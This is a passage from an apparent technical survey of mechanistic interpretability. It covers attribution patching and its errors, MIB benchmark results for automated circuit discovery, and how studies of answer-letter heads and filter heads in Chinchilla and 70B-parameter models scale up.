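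In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each of them once, for a single pair of prompts, would take about 1,400 times as many interventions as the BBQ sweep. The Chinchilla team treated each MLP layer as one component, which kept the search manageable but left out some useful detail within the layers. They recommended neurons or groups of neurons as the better unit for future work.

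### Estimating patches instead of running them

Attribution patching avoids most of this cost by estimating the effect of every patch at once. If a component's activation is $n(x)$ on the original prompt and $n(x')$ on the second prompt, the estimate is

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n(x)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the measure of the output, such as the loss. This multiplies the change in the activation by the slope of the output at its original value. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components there are.

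The estimate can be badly wrong when the slope changes along the way, as it does with attention. In the tetrahedron example from earlier, patching a query equal to $k_A$ in place of one equal to $k_C$ raises the attention to A by 93 percentage points. But the estimate is only 13 points, because it uses the slope at the starting point, where C already gets 95% of the attention and the softmax is nearly flat. A correct-letter head that attends decisively to one label is close to a worst case, at least for estimates of what its queries and keys do.

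Kramár and colleagues fix this for queries and keys by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the slope only for the rest of the model. As described, the fix doesn't cover earlier components that act through a later head's query, such as Chinchilla's content gatherers.

They also found a problem with components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises a logit by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total of 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total drops to 0.01, and the head looks ten times less important than it is. To correct for this, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Direct and total effects often disagreed in Chinchilla, so this error could well matter there. But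 the published results are for Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and Chinchilla appears only as an example of the computation required.

Another solution, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several steps between the two activations. In the tetrahedron example, five evenly spaced steps bring the estimate to 93 points, the right answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes relevance patching, which needs only one backward pass. It replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) keeps the attribution patching estimate for most heads and applies a second-order correction only where the estimate looks unreliable.

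All of these methods produce a ranking that someone should check. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the top candidates directly, then patching random groups of the remaining components to bound what the ranking could have missed.

### How well automated methods do on multiple choice

*MIB* compares such methods on the colour-copying task and on the science questions of ARC. Here a circuit is a set of edges (connections between components). Each method ranks the edges. The benchmark then keeps a fraction $k$ of them, replaces everything else with activations from a second prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

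$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference in logits between the right answer and the second prompt's answer, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The main score is the average distance from 1 over all circuit sizes:

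$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

In the results below, lower values are better. The node-scoring methods score each dimension of a component's output rather than edges. The information flow routes method keeps an edge when the sender's output is similar to the receiver's input, and it uses no patching.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, colours | Gemma 2 2B, colours | Llama 3.1 8B, colours | Gemma 2 2B, ARC-Easy | Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge |
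|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.36 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| With integrated gradients (activations) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
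| Nodes, with integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.20 | – | – | – | – | – |

Attribution patching on edges does far better than chance on every task, and it runs on models for which exact patching is too slow. In the one multiple-choice case where both ran, attribution patching beat exact patching by a wide margin, although it only approximates it. *MIB* suggests that exact patching may have done worse because it used fewer examples, and that measuring edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

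These scores are weaker evidence for small circuits than they appear to be. A random ranking scores about 0.74 because its circuits do almost nothing until they contain more than half of the edges. The distance stays at 1 for the first half of the range and averages 0.5 for the second, which gives 0.75. By the same arithmetic, a method whose circuits do nothing up to 5% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 10% onwards would score 0.075, about as well as the best methods in the table. Circuits with under 1% of the edges barely affect the score, yet people usually mean circuits of that size when they say that a few components explain a behaviour.

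A companion score averages $f$ itself, so circuits that help the right answer score higher. On the colour task in Llama, the best method, which ranks nodes with integrated gradients, gets 1.87. Its circuits favour the right answer almost twice as strongly as the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that work against it. Such circuits may be useful for finding the helpful components, but they describe the model's behaviour poorly.

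Newer methods have improved some of these numbers. Arad and colleagues report that combining four methods lowered the distance to 0.04 for Qwen on the colour task, but there are no results for this combination on Gemma or Llama. Another entry discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. It got 0.03 for Gemma on ARC-Easy, but 0.45 for Llama on the colour task, where plain attribution patching gets 0.09. The colour task's private test set has only 50 questions, so differences of a few hundredths don't mean much.

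Automation has greatly reduced the work of finding components, though mostly in models well below Chinchilla's size. The largest model in *MIB* has 8 billion parameters. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier method, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, has been applied to CodeLlama-13B. None of these methods produces a description of what an edge carries.

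### Readable code or a faithful description

Lieberum and colleagues had to trade readability against faithfulness to the model when they wrote pseudocode for the correct-letter heads. A name like "item number" suggests that the labels don't matter, so the code leaves out the fact that the heads' signal is weaker when the labels are unfamiliar. The code predicts that a head will work normally on a list labelled 1, 2, C, D, but the actual head might not.

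Adding a strength for each kind of label would make the code more accurate, but someone would have to measure that strength for every new kind, and the code would no longer predict anything about labels nobody had tried. The full matrices reproduce the head exactly but explain very little. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that code-like descriptions may be good enough for a rough account of how a whole circuit works, while more detailed analysis probably has to use the linear algebra.

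Later work has made this trade-off measurable. *MIB*'s score for the item number reached 84 to 100% in the best layers with learned directions. A description that predicts 84% of the answers still leaves out something that affects the other 16%. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) takes a similar approach to stories about what characters believe. It describes attention as following a pointer. An early token gets a reference, and one copy of it sits next to the information the model will use, while another sits at the token where the model will use it. When the two copies match, an attention head retrieves the information. This description is readable and similar to the account of correct-letter heads, and interventions can test each part.

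### How deep later studies of large models went

Researchers had already examined individual attention heads in a model of about Chinchilla's size. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) ranked the heads of OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta, by their importance for different tasks and measured the effect of removing the least important ones. The Chinchilla study went further by examining what the heads' queries and keys contain.

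Most later work on 70-billion-parameter models only locates the heads involved. Tulchinskii and colleagues found heads in Llama 3.1 70B that pick the right option, and the LessWrong post on prompts that put the options before the question ranked that model's heads by direct effect. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the causal effects of single heads in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B and plotted where the important ones attend.

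The study of filter heads in Llama-3.3-70B by Sen Sharma and colleagues is the clearest exception. Patching one head at a time was often too weak to change the answer, which they attribute partly to other heads working against the change. They therefore learned a mask that selects a whole group of heads together. They then tested whether the proposed explanation, that the queries contain the criterion for the search, holds for criteria they hadn't used to find the heads:

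| Criterion | Transferred queries select the intended item |
|---|---|
| Type of object (used to find the heads) | 86% |
| A person's profession | 84% |
| The country of a landmark | 58% |
| A person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

The queries also transferred between languages and list formats, and still worked about 80% of the time with seven wrong items in the list. These results are much better evidence about new inputs than the Chinchilla study could provide, and they show a clear limit, since the heads handle meaning but not sound. But they cover only one step of the task, and no study has traced a 70-billion-parameter model's whole computation from question to answer letter.

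Frontier models are probably much larger still. Anthropic's feature-level studies cover Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size isn't public. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists circuit discovery in models with hundreds of billions of parameters as a direction for future research.

### Is finding the components the easy part?

The Chinchilla study is arguably good news for scaling circuit analysis. Using methods developed on tiny models, it found a few dozen components that account for most of the model's choice of letter. Researchers had expected larger models to spread a computation over more components and to have more redundancy, which would have made circuits harder to find. The decision heads in four model families suggest that the finding isn't peculiar to Chinchilla.

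*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) partly supports this reading. It compares circuits for three simple tasks in six sizes of model, from 160 million to 7 billion parameters, and finds that attention type is a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit is than model size. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share their keys and values, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads. In models with ordinary multi-head attention, they were spread over tens to hundreds. This rule doesn't seem to hold for every task. Olmo 2 7B uses ordinary multi-head attention, yet one decision head restores 36 points of the right answer's probability under persuasion, and the next-best head restores 11. The paper also tests no models above 7 billion parameters, so it can't show what happens at 70 billion or beyond.

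The choice of task also made success more likely. The answer had to be one of four letters at one known position, and the team studied only the last, mechanical part of the circuit, on six topics where Chinchilla does well. They did not study how the model retrieves the facts it needs, such as that sunlight is renewable, and they have no evidence about what the same heads do in ordinary text. For a behaviour with a less restricted output, the components might not be as easy to list as the 45 found here.

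The evidence better supports the less optimistic reading, that finding the components is the easy part. Finding them took a lot of manual work, but it succeeded, and automation has since made it less laborious. It is still unclear whether the heads match place, letter or both, and finding them faster wouldn't have helped with that. The study lacked a set of prompts in which place and letter point to different options, and outside researchers can't run that test because DeepMind hasn't released Chinchilla's weights.

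Scale may have little to do with this difficulty. Nanda guesses that features are about this messy in models of every size. If so, small models would be better for studying them because experiments run much faster. Models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters show similar complications, such as the detour through A to D in Olmo and Qwen and the loss of accuracy with random letters. That makes the guess plausible, but these models also differ in training data and architecture.

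The smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task, so in 2023 nobody could compare sizes within that family. Qwen 2.5 models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and even the smallest can answer colour-copying questions by letter. Running the shuffled-label test on each size would show whether the code for an option's position gets cleaner, messier or neither as models grow.
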